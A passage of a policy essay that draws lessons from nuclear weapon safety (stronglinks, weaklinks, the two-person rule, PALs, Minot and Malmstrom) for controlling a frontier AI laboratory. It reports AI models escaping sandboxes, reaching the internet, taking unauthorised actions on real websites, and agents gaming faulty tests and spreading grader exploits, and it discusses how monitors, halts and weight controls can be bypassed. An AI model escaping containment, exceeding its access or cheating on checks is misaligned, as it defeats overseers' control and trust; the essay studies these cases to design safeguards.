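On impact, the aircraft's wiring tears and puts 28 volts on the cables leading into the bomb. In 1961 that voltage might have turned the ready/safe switch. In this design, the intent stronglink stays in its safe state because a steady voltage is the wrong pattern. The barrier keeps out current from cables that touch the casing elsewhere.

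As the fire takes hold, the boards and wires outside the exclusion region char and connect unpredictably. The protection stays the same however they connect, so the engineers don't need to know how. Heat then spreads inward, and at 250°C the weaklink fails. After that, the bomb can't fire electrically even if someone enters every correct code. If the fire later reaches 600°C, the stronglinks and barrier may fail, but any current that gets through will reach a firing set that can no longer work.

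The dangerous case is a fire that heats the bomb unevenly. If one end were at 650°C while the other was still at 200°C, a stronglink at the hot end could fail before a weaklink at the cool end. Designers therefore try to put the weaklink next to the stronglink, so that both are exposed to the same conditions in an accident. The weaklink must also survive the heat, cold and vibration of ordinary service, because the weapon will not work if it fails.

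The protections described so far are all electrical. The fire can still set off the high explosive directly, as the impact did at Palomares. One-point safety then makes a nuclear yield very unlikely, but it does not stop the explosion from scattering plutonium.

### Safer explosive and tougher pits

Insensitive high explosive reduces that danger. The US weapons programme uses explosives based on the compound TATB, which resist shock and heat so well that the Department of Energy treats the chance of accidental detonation as negligible in its standards. In the burning bomber, such an explosive would probably burn without detonating. Burning still releases plutonium, because intense heat can turn the metal into particles fine enough to drift. A fire-resistant pit encloses the plutonium in a continuous shell that holds the molten, highly corrosive metal long enough for crews to put out the fire.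 The two features work best together, because a detonation would break the shell.

Some warheads have neither. Insensitive explosive is heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind, and a missile can carry only so much over a given distance. The military requirement for some weapons left no room for it. *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia fact sheet from 2008, acknowledges that limits on mass and volume "precluded perfect implementation" of the safety and security principles. Such warheads still have to meet the numerical criteria, but those set no limit on scattered plutonium, so designers could more easily put performance ahead of insensitive explosive.

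### Keeping the model off the live internet

For the reference laboratory, the closest equivalent to an exclusion region is a training cluster with no path to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, takes this approach. OpenAI tightened its rules after its models got past the controls on an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face.

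A detailed summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. During research it therefore depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It nests three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model can access, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer underneath, and a boundary that cuts off the whole cluster from the internet. OpenAI keeps testing these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. The company wants stricter control at this stage partly because research can involve very large groups of agents. It used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, the same number of copies assumed earlier for the reference laboratory.

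This isolation is weaker than a warhead's, because a model with hacking skills can search software for flaws, which a fire cannot do to a metal barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to OpenAI's disclosure that models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. Where possible, the reference laboratory should leave out a cable rather than rely on a software rule to block traffic. It would also have to retest its barriers for each new model, since a more skilled model may get through a barrier that held against the last one.

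Isolation also has drawbacks. A model that learns to do research without the live web has to practise on stored copies of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that higher security standards brought "great cost and delays" to the company's frontier research, and that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A laboratory in a hurry will be tempted to skimp on these protections, much as weapon designers were tempted to avoid insensitive explosive because of its extra weight.

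The larger difficulty is that isolation protects the laboratory best during training and testing, and much less once the model starts to do useful work. A warhead's gateways need to let a signal through only once, at the moment of use, but the reference laboratory's internal copies of its model would work through their gateways all day. OpenAI faces the same problem when it moves a model from research to internal deployment, where the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this move a major change in risk, and after it relies mainly on alignment, automated filters and monitoring rather than containment.

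### An authorisation that no accident can produce

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows what can happen when a model's ordinary output is enough to trigger a real action. The company reported on 9 October that its model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form when it should not have and working around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in the summer. It responded by adding isolation, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

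In ENDS terms, a model that can act on the live web by producing text is like a bomb that arms at 28 volts, because the signal that triggers it is common in its surroundings. A sentence such as "the security team has approved this" might appear in an email, a web page, a test prompt or the model's own reasoning. If such a sentence can authorise a destructive action, one will eventually do so by accident.

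The reference laboratory could borrow the intent stronglink fairly directly. Before the model could take a destructive action on a live system, separate software would require a long random code that an authorised person had issued for that one action. The code would be kept out of everything the model could read, and a wrong entry would lock the action until a person investigated. The chance of guessing a code of 128 random binary digits in one try is about one in 3 × 10³⁸, far lower than any stronglink has to achieve.

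That figure covers only accidents, such as lightning strikes. A model or an attacker might send a tired officer a request to enter the code, and an officer who approves 200 requests a day will soon stop reading them. The laboratory would have to require a code for few enough actions that requests stay unusual.

The trajectory stronglink is harder to copy, as the incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July suggest. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because an outside evaluator's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks they may have interpreted contrary evidence in a way that let them keep believing this. The error nearly reverses the one at Goldsboro, where an accident looked like real use to the bomb's sensors, because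 here real use may have looked like an exercise to the model. A laboratory should therefore have equipment outside the model check whether a system is live, and should never make a safeguard depend on the prompt's description of the model's surroundings.

### A necessary part that fails first

A weaklink for an AI model would be something the model needs to run and that fails before containment does. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that works somewhat like this. It tracks every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks that each job still has permission and stops producing output if it doesn't. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the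 software blocks every request until the service returns. The system already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs.

The 35 seconds start when a person decides to intervene or a monitoring program triggers an intervention. Much can happen before then. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from its training environment on 20 September. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, yet the job ran on for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

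At the reference laboratory's assumed pace of about one action every nine seconds per copy, 10,000 copies would take roughly a million actions in the 15 minutes before anyone notices the problem and another 40,000 in the 35 seconds the halt takes. Faster detection would therefore help more than a faster halt. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, which removes human delay in that one case. This resembles putting the weaklink next to the stronglink, since the breach itself triggers the shutdown.

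Unlike a weaklink, which cannot be restored once it melts, Control Room is reversible, so whoever controls it can turn the model back on. It also works only on computers programmed to check with it before running the model. A thief could avoid the check by copying the weights to another machine and running them with different software. An agency that held its own copy could do the same, unless the laboratory had built the check into the agency's hardware. One option is to keep the weights encrypted and hold the key in a chip that erases it when someone tampers with the machine. This would irreversibly disable the model on that machine, but it would not affect a copy that someone had already decrypted and taken away.

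A part that fails first also threatens the "always" half of the requirement. A thermal weaklink can be built to fail in a fuel fire but not on a hot day because the temperatures are far apart. It is harder to set a rule for a permission service, because a lost connection could mean a routine network fault or an attack. If an agency's model is defending a government network when the link to the laboratory goes down, a rule that stops the model whenever it loses contact would shut off the defence while it is needed. The laboratory might let emergency copies run for a fixed number of hours on a permission granted in advance, and accept the risk that a stolen copy could run for just as long.

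### Safeguards that do not share one model's faults

Anthropic's review of the July incidents is a little like the Jones memo. The company found that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. It has since added monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect, and it asks outside evaluators to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. OpenAI has gone further towards independent safeguards in its network design. It aims to prevent an intruder or model that compromises one job or supporting service from reaching the internet through that alone.

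OpenAI lists four layers of defence: alignment, containment, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. At least two of these, alignment and monitoring, can fail from the same cause, so the layers are not fully independent. Monitoring works better when a model writes out its reasoning honestly, including any intention to cheat. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really doing. Such a mistake might make the model behave worse and also make the bad behaviour harder to detect through monitoring.

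A similar problem arises if one model monitors another. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Because copies share the same weights, a model monitored by its own copy is like a weapon with two stronglinks that accept the same pattern. The reference laboratory should use a monitor from a different developer, or at least one with different training data. It should also have some safeguards that contain no model, such as a device that cuts the network connection when it detects traffic to an unapproved address, whatever the model's reason for sending it.

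### No melting point for a model

ENDS works because its critical parts depend on simple facts about materials, which Donnell calls the first principles of physics and chemistry. Engineers can measure the temperature at which a small sample of a metal or plastic melts, and other pieces of the same material will melt at nearly the same temperature. Engineers can therefore claim that the weaklink will fail first, even in a kind of fire that nobody anticipated.

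No comparable theory predicts when or how an AI model will fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats a rigorous safety case as a long-term aim. The company doubts that it can yet match the standard of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Measuring a small model therefore reveals much less about the next model than melting a sample of metal reveals about the next piece.

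Anthropic has made something like a burned board room. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's production models did not behave that badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can cause wider misbehaviour, and it gives the reference laboratory a reason to inspect its training environments as strictly as a weapons plant inspects safety-critical parts. But the experiment doesn't show how many flawed environments a model can be trained on without misbehaving more widely, and Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause.

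Sandia's engineers had no theory of how burning circuit boards behave either, so they stopped relying on the boards and moved safety into a few parts they did understand. The reference laboratory can do the same wherever the danger has to pass through something outside the model, such as a network cable, a permission check or an encryption key. *What is Surety* ranks safeguards on four levels. From lowest to highest, these rely on systems working as expected, alert human operators, engineered safety features, and the laws of nature and mathematics. A missing cable or a random code comes close to the top level, at least against accidents.

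Some of the laboratory's requirements have no such outside part. When a health agency's copy answers a question about a pathogen, the answer itself may be dangerous, and it leaves by the same route as every useful answer. A filter can check it first, but the filter is usually another trained model. To prevent dangerous answers, the laboratory would have to rely on evaluations and monitoring, and it should not call the result assured safety in the weapons engineers' sense.

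## Controlling who has access, and the two-person rule

Stronglinks and weaklinks protect a weapon against fires, crashes and stray voltages. They do much less against a technician who is allowed to open the weapon and knows how it works. The armed forces and the weapons laboratories guard against that person's mistakes and bad intentions by limiting who may go near a weapon and never leaving anyone alone with it.

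### Two people who both know the task

The Department of Defense calls the two-person rule the most important aspect of procedural security. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have a security clearance, a current certification from a reliability programme and knowledge of the task. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other.

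The two-person rule depends heavily on both people knowing the task. A guard watching a technician replace a cable would notice if the technician walked off with a component, but not if the technician fitted the wrong cable, by accident or on purpose. A second technician would notice both. Pairing an expert with a novice therefore breaks the rule, even if both are certified.

The task goes ahead only if both people allow it. This helps with "never" but makes "always" harder to meet, because the task has to wait if either person falls ill. The rule can't stop two people who conspire, which is one reason many weapons also have coded locks (permissive action links).

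### Getting certified and staying certified

The Department of Defense certifies people through its Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, and the Department of Energy through its Human Reliability Program. Anyone outside these programs needs an escort near a weapon.

Screening starts with a background investigation and a security clearance. A medical evaluation establishes whether the candidate is fit for the work. Officials review the candidate's personnel file and any other relevant information available locally, and verify that the candidate is professionally qualified for the post. In a final interview, an official stresses how important the duties are, and the candidate can disclose anything that might affect the decision. A certifying official then judges the candidate's overall reliability.

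The programmes re-evaluate certified people periodically and review any information that raises doubts about their judgement. Those who no longer meet the standard lose their nuclear duties. The economist Lloyd Dumas, who collected the Pentagon's figures for the late Cold War, counted more than 4,000 permanent removals a year out of roughly 100,000 certified people. Common reasons included drug and alcohol abuse and poor conduct, so the programmes rarely remove spies and mostly remove people who might make a serious mistake.

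Continuing evaluation relies heavily on colleagues who speak up. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of stealing data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is enough to make reporting worthwhile, but in most cases colleagues apparently had nothing to report.

### Minot and Malmstrom

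On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but the six under one wing still had live nuclear warheads. Managers had changed which missiles were to fly, but the crew in the storage bunker was working from an outdated schedule.

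Four groups could have discovered that the missiles under one wing carried nuclear warheads instead of dummies. The crew that took the missiles out of storage should have checked each warhead but didn't, and the crews that towed and loaded them didn't catch the error either. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which did carry dummies. The aircraft stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale, and sat there for about nine hours before a ground crew noticed. Nobody in the Air Force knew for about 36 hours that six nuclear weapons had left their bunker.

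The Air Force's investigation found that airmen at both bases had become lax about the weapons-handling rules. A Defense Science Board review, led by the retired general Larry Welch, attributed the decline to years of falling attention to nuclear work after the Cold War. If four independent checks each missed one live warhead in 100, all four would fail together about once in 100 million loadings, so these checks can hardly have been independent. Each crew presumably assumed that the previous crew had looked. Once the missiles had left the bunker as supposed dummies, nobody had any reason to apply the two-person rule or any other nuclear procedure.

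In January 2014, a cheating scandal among launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana became public. Launch officers there work in pairs in underground control centres and take monthly tests on their procedures. Air Force investigators looking into illegal drugs discovered that officers were texting each other the answers to a test. By the end of the month, the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch officers, for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it.

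Most of the officers who cheated probably didn't need to cheat to pass. When the Air Force retested its launch officers, about 95% passed. The pass mark was 90%, but Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said commanders used the scores to decide promotions and officers felt they had to get 100%. Nine commanders lost their posts, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

All of these officers had passed the reliability screening. Screening finds individuals who fall short of what their unit expects, so it works poorly in a unit where half the members share the same fault. The cheating also undermined the two-person rule, because the rule depends on both people knowing the task, and the test scores were the evidence that they did.

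### Whether a second person makes things safer

Three years before Minot, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan offered an explanation for such failures. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites, he argued that extra safeguards can reduce safety. Two guards may miss the same thing for the same reason, and each extra guard is another potential thief. People tend to check less carefully when they know someone else is checking, and managers who trust a backup may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

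Two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994 after each relied on the other's judgement, according to *Friendly Fire* (2000), a reconstruction of the incident by Scott Snook, an Army officer. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and asked the second pilot to confirm. The second pilot also flew past and could not identify them, but reported only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement, and the pair shot the helicopters down, killing all 26 people aboard.

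Researchers on high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. From the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power companies, which make very few serious errors for the amount of dangerous work they do. On a carrier, several people watch each landing and any of them can wave the aircraft off. Researchers in this field often tell the story of a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day the commander praised the sailor in front of the crew.

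Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), had challenged this view with a long list of close calls in the US nuclear forces, which had seemed a model of reliability. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had described what very reliable organisations do and had never claimed that these practices make accidents impossible.

The two sides differ less than they seem, because a carrier crew gets far more practice at catching errors than a weapons crew does. Aircraft land many times a day, and a bad approach is obvious within seconds, whereas an airman can check dummy warheads for years without finding a live one. Sagan's warning seems the better guide to nuclear custody. The Berkeley research suggests a remedy: planting errors for checkers to find and rewarding them for speaking up.

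If two people each miss one error in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 1/100 × 1/100 of the time, or once in 10,000. Joint misses are more common when some misses have a cause that affects both people, such as an outdated schedule. If a tenth of each person's misses have such a cause, these alone produce a joint miss once in 1,000. The other nine-tenths, if independent, add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008, which brings the total to 0.00108, or about one in 900. The pair still misses only about a ninth as many errors as one person would, but nearly eleven times as many as it would if all the misses were independent.

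Adding a third person with the same overlap improves the rate only slightly, to about one in 1,000, because all three miss the errors that have a shared cause. Halving the shared causes would help more, improving the original pair's rate to about one in 1,700.

If two people relax in the way Sagan describes, the pair can do worse than one careful person. With the same overlap of a tenth, this happens when each of the two misses more than about 6.5 errors in 100, and a checker who signs without looking misses far more than that.

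### Four acts that should need two people

The reference laboratory cannot assign two people to each of the 100 million actions its model takes in a day. It should reserve the two-person rule for a few acts that could do great harm and are hard to undo. The table lists four such acts and what the second person would need to be able to detect in each.

| Act | The second person must be able to detect | Second person's team |
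|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | An unapproved destination, or more copies than the request covers | Security |
| Starting a large training run | An open network path, missing monitoring, or training tasks that nobody has inspected | Safety |
| Widening a model's permissions | Access that the task does not need, especially to machines holding the weights | Owners of the system the model would enter |
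| Switching off monitoring | A false reason, or an outage longer than the repair needs | Federal overseer |

The second person comes from another team because people on the same team share schedules, assumptions and a boss. Any one authorised person should be able to stop a model, but restarting it should require two.

Another possible lesson from Minot is that the rule should not depend on anyone realising that it applies. An engineer who thinks a file holds an old test model will not ask for a second approval. The storage system should therefore block any copying of a weights file until two people approve it, whatever the job is called.

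In a 2024 report based on interviews with more than 30 experts, RAND recommends similar controls. The third of its five security levels is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. At that level, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the software must not let one person override this rule.

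RAND's fourth security level, meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers, also requires at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Otherwise an intruder with two stolen logins could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. Physical security at this level is stricter than the nuclear two-person rule, because even two people together need further approval to reach the machines.

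Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes a working system of this kind. An employee who needs access to model weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must authorise the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

This control is weaker than the nuclear rule in two ways. The second person only approves the request, whereas a second weapons technician watches until the work is done. The security standard behind the control also does not cover attacks by "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request that access. The control is mainly useful against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. The nuclear rule is meant to guard against trusted employees, so the reference laboratory should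 have the second person follow the whole session, at least when someone copies weights.

### How many people should have access

At its third level, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Some experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

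The two-person rule gives some support for limiting how many people have access. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal the weights given a chance (an invented and probably pessimistic figure). The chance that at least two are willing is about 1.7% among 20 people with access and about 26% among 100. Two willing employees would still have to find each other and arrange to work as a pair, so the laboratory should assign partners at random.

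Limits on output also slow a thief down. RAND suggests that each researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month. At four bits per parameter, a usable version of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes. One researcher would need almost 17 years to take that much out, while ten working together would need 20 months. RAND advises a generous safety margin because even part of a model may be dangerous.

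Access to the running model also needs rules, because someone can use an internal model to do harm without having access to its weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends tiered access to internal models, based on what each person needs and possibly on security clearance.

### Checking work that an AI wrote

The two-person rule requires a second person who understands the work. This requirement is becoming harder for AI laboratories to meet. Stix and colleagues report that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. An engineer who approves such code may be the first person to read it and may have no colleague who can explain it.

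The reference laboratory's copies also write far too much code for people to review carefully. If they wrote two million lines a day and a careful reviewer could read 2,000 (both invented figures), reading everything once would take 1,000 reviewers, and reading it twice would take 2,000. Even at much lower volumes, reviewers would start approving code on trust, and the miss rate would pass the level at which two people are worse than one.

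The laboratory should keep its critical code small enough for two people to understand. Weapons designers limit the number of safety-critical parts, and RAND similarly recommends that the software around the weights offer only simple kinds of access and use very little outside code. Two engineers can properly understand a few thousand lines that rarely change, and they could do the same for the permission system and the switch that turns monitoring off. The laboratory would have to accept that no two people understand most of the remaining code, and should keep that code away from the weights.

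Before a training run, two people can confirm that the network is closed and monitoring is on, but neither can tell from the settings how the trained model will behave. The two-person rule therefore protects against a careless or unauthorised start but does little to prevent a bad result.

### An AI as the second person

AI reviewers could read all the code, and developers already use them. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude was helping to review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Whether an AI could count as one of the two people depends largely on whether it shares the faults of whoever did the work.

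The best evidence so far comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a set of 17 experiments on AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

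In one of the experiments, Vaid added an AI reviewer that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the code, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, but the result suggests that a copy doesn't always share the writer's blind spots. However, code written to fit a test is fairly easy to recognise, and a reviewer might do much worse on a flaw that another copy had tried to disguise.

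Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. Of the 172 agents that came next, 59 cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected. They had apparently learned a method that worked. At Malmstrom, too, many officers knew that their colleagues were cheating. A laboratory that relied on AI reviewers would have to both reject such work and remove it from view, though Vaid has not yet tested whether removal helps.

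A reviewer that has seen many accepted cheats might also start to accept them. The experiment with the AI reviewer didn't test this, but in other experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. As a precaution, the laboratory should start each review with a fresh copy of the reviewer that has no access to the team's earlier work.

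Using a different developer's model may help too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another group found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the laboratory would have to test its own pair of models on its own work. At least four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on a single model, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

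A second person also needs the power to stop the work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through their shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents reported the cheating but, according to Vaid, had no tools to stop it. In Vaid's own experiments, warnings worked well only if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

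A laboratory can measure how often two AI reviewers miss the same fault, which gives them a clear advantage over people. It could plant 5,000 known faults and have both reviewers look for them. If each misses one in 100 and the misses are independent, both should miss the same fault about once every two trials. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, both should miss about five of the same faults in each trial. Two people might need years to finish one trial, while two AI reviewers could probably finish it in a day and repeat it after every retraining.

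For the four acts in the table, the laboratory should still require two people and use an AI reviewer as an extra check. The model being copied, trained or given new permissions may be closely related to the reviewer, and nobody yet knows how a reviewer behaves when a decision affects its own successor. For the large volume of ordinary code, an AI reviewer is probably better than the realistic alternative, which is a person who skims.

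### Reliability screening for AI staff

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the people who operate, maintain and oversee AI must be reliable and capable as it becomes more powerful and armed forces adopt it. Panda acknowledges that nuclear personnel reliability programmes have had lapses but thinks the principle is sound. Panda also points to reported cases in which contact with AI systems changed how people behaved.

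An engineer at the reference laboratory might spend all day in conversation with the model and come to trust it more than they trust the security team. This risk would be new to a reliability programme, because nuclear technicians don't converse with warheads. Evaluators could at least ask about it in periodic evaluations, although there is no established test for it and they could easily mistake enthusiasm for a problem.

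RAND's account of how spies recruit people gives another reason to keep evaluating staff. Recruiters can hide that they work for a foreign government. One might pose as an activist with a plan to slow AI down and approach an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast. A clearance investigation that looks for disloyalty would pass this loyal employee. Training staff and requiring a second person for every copy of the weights would be better protection.

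Screening has drawbacks. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggest giving AI companies more access to government vetting programmes, but warn that overly strict security rules could limit innovation and harm US competitiveness. A government laboratory would already have the vetting programmes, but it would compete for staff with companies that can pay more and ask less of their staff. RAND's third level involves extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. If that included medical and financial records, some good candidates would refuse, and some employees might avoid treatment for depression or drinking for fear of losing their jobs.

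The largest drawback would probably be the loss of foreign staff. Security clearances are almost always limited to citizens. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions had come from China, slightly more than from the United States. If every employee needed a clearance, the laboratory would lose much of the talent it needs to build a frontier model.

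It could avoid most of this by fully screening only the people who can do serious damage alone or in pairs. RAND's caps add up to at most 170 people with special access to the weights, and the staff who approve training runs, permissions and monitoring changes might add a few dozen. Everyone else could use the model through an ordinary interface after a normal background check.

This division protects the weights much better than it protects ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) warned that some of the techniques behind a better model can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, and a two-person rule can't control what a researcher remembers. The laboratory could keep its most valuable methods within the screened group, but researchers improve methods by discussing them, so too small a group would slow the work. The laboratory should probably accept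 more risk with ideas than with weights, because a thief who has only an idea still needs the data, computers and skill to train a model with it.

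## Controlling use with codes and authority

Screening and the two-person rule work only while the organisation that applies them holds the weapon. By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases across Europe, where its custody of them was weak. It wanted a control that would keep working after someone else took possession of a weapon.

### Token custody in Europe

US law required Americans to keep possession of the nuclear weapons they had assigned to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). In late 1960 members of Congress toured the bases to see how this worked. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled finding "just a token custody" on the American side. He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which allied officers seized the weapons.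 One base depended on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

Sandia engineer Donald Wilkes had already invented a switch that closed only when it received a coded series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. According to Stevens, two Sandia colleagues described it to Harold Agnew of Los Alamos at a routine briefing, and Agnew then joined the congressional tour as scientific adviser. He returned from the tour with the idea of using the switch to keep a weapon locked until higher authority sent the code.

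President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy signed on 6 June, ordered "permissive links" for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether US or allied forces would use it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated the cost of five options. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered only some missiles and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the most extensive, at about $23 million.

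Wiesner's memo listed four possible objectives for the locks, each technically harder than the one before:

- stop a single disturbed individual from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- prevent unauthorised use by US or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
- make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner expected the available locks to be "probably decisive" against a lone individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. The locks could not fully meet the last objective, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

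### How the locks differ

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents a weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. A short code can be enough if the lock limits the number of tries. With a six-digit code and no limit, a thief who tried one code a second would get through all one million codes in less than 12 days. If the lock jams after ten wrong tries, the thief's chance of guessing the code is one in 100,000. This protection weakens if weapons share a code. Someone who stole 100 weapons with the same code would have 1,000 guesses, and a one in 1,000 chance of finding it.

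The Department of Defense distinguishes PALs from three other kinds of use control. System coded control locks the missile or bomber, so crews on land, in submarines and in the air need a code that arrives from outside once the President has authorised use. A command disablement system lets a person break essential parts of a warhead without an explosion, which would be useful if a base were about to be captured. An active protection system senses tampering and automatically damages or destroys critical parts. These last two systems sacrifice the weapon to keep anyone from using it, and not every weapon has them.

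Sandia has always kept use control separate from detonation safety, with different hardware and development teams. Both usually rely on open switches in the warhead's wiring. Stevens explains that a use-control switch should close soon after the authorisation arrives, so that the weapon is ready, but a safety switch such as a stronglink should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target.

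In a dispute over the B61-5 bomb, readiness took priority over safety. The ageing F-4 fighters that carried the bomb in Europe had no equipment to send its stronglink signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead bypassed the stronglink when it loaded the bombs, so the aircraft stood on peacetime alert with one of the two detonation safety features disabled.

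### Resistance, and the eight zeros

The armed forces disliked PALs from the beginning. Some official studies in 1961 rejected hardware altogether and held that ordinary security was enough. The device was called a "prescribed action link" at the time, and the services insisted on changing the first word to "permissive". Early batteries and chargers were unreliable, which probably added to the dislike. Stevens reports that officers later accosted him over the locks.

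General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces, raised their main objection when he told Holifield's committee that a hastily developed device could in effect disarm the United States. If a nuclear strike destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, American troops would be left with weapons they could not use. Holifield partly agreed. The committee had wanted locks to prevent theft and sabotage at allied bases, and it thought they were an unnecessary obstacle on weapons aboard US ships.

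Wiesner would have let commanders at any level hold the codes, and let the government release them to the American custodian in the field in an emergency. Once the custodian had the codes, the weapon would be as ready to use, and as weakly controlled, as it was before the lock was added.

Something close to this seems to have happened with the Minuteman, a US-based intercontinental missile. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off deciding on locks until they had a feasibility report. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later alleged that the Air Force set the launch code to eight zeros and kept it until 1977, because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launch. The military denied this to Congress. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's statement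 that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

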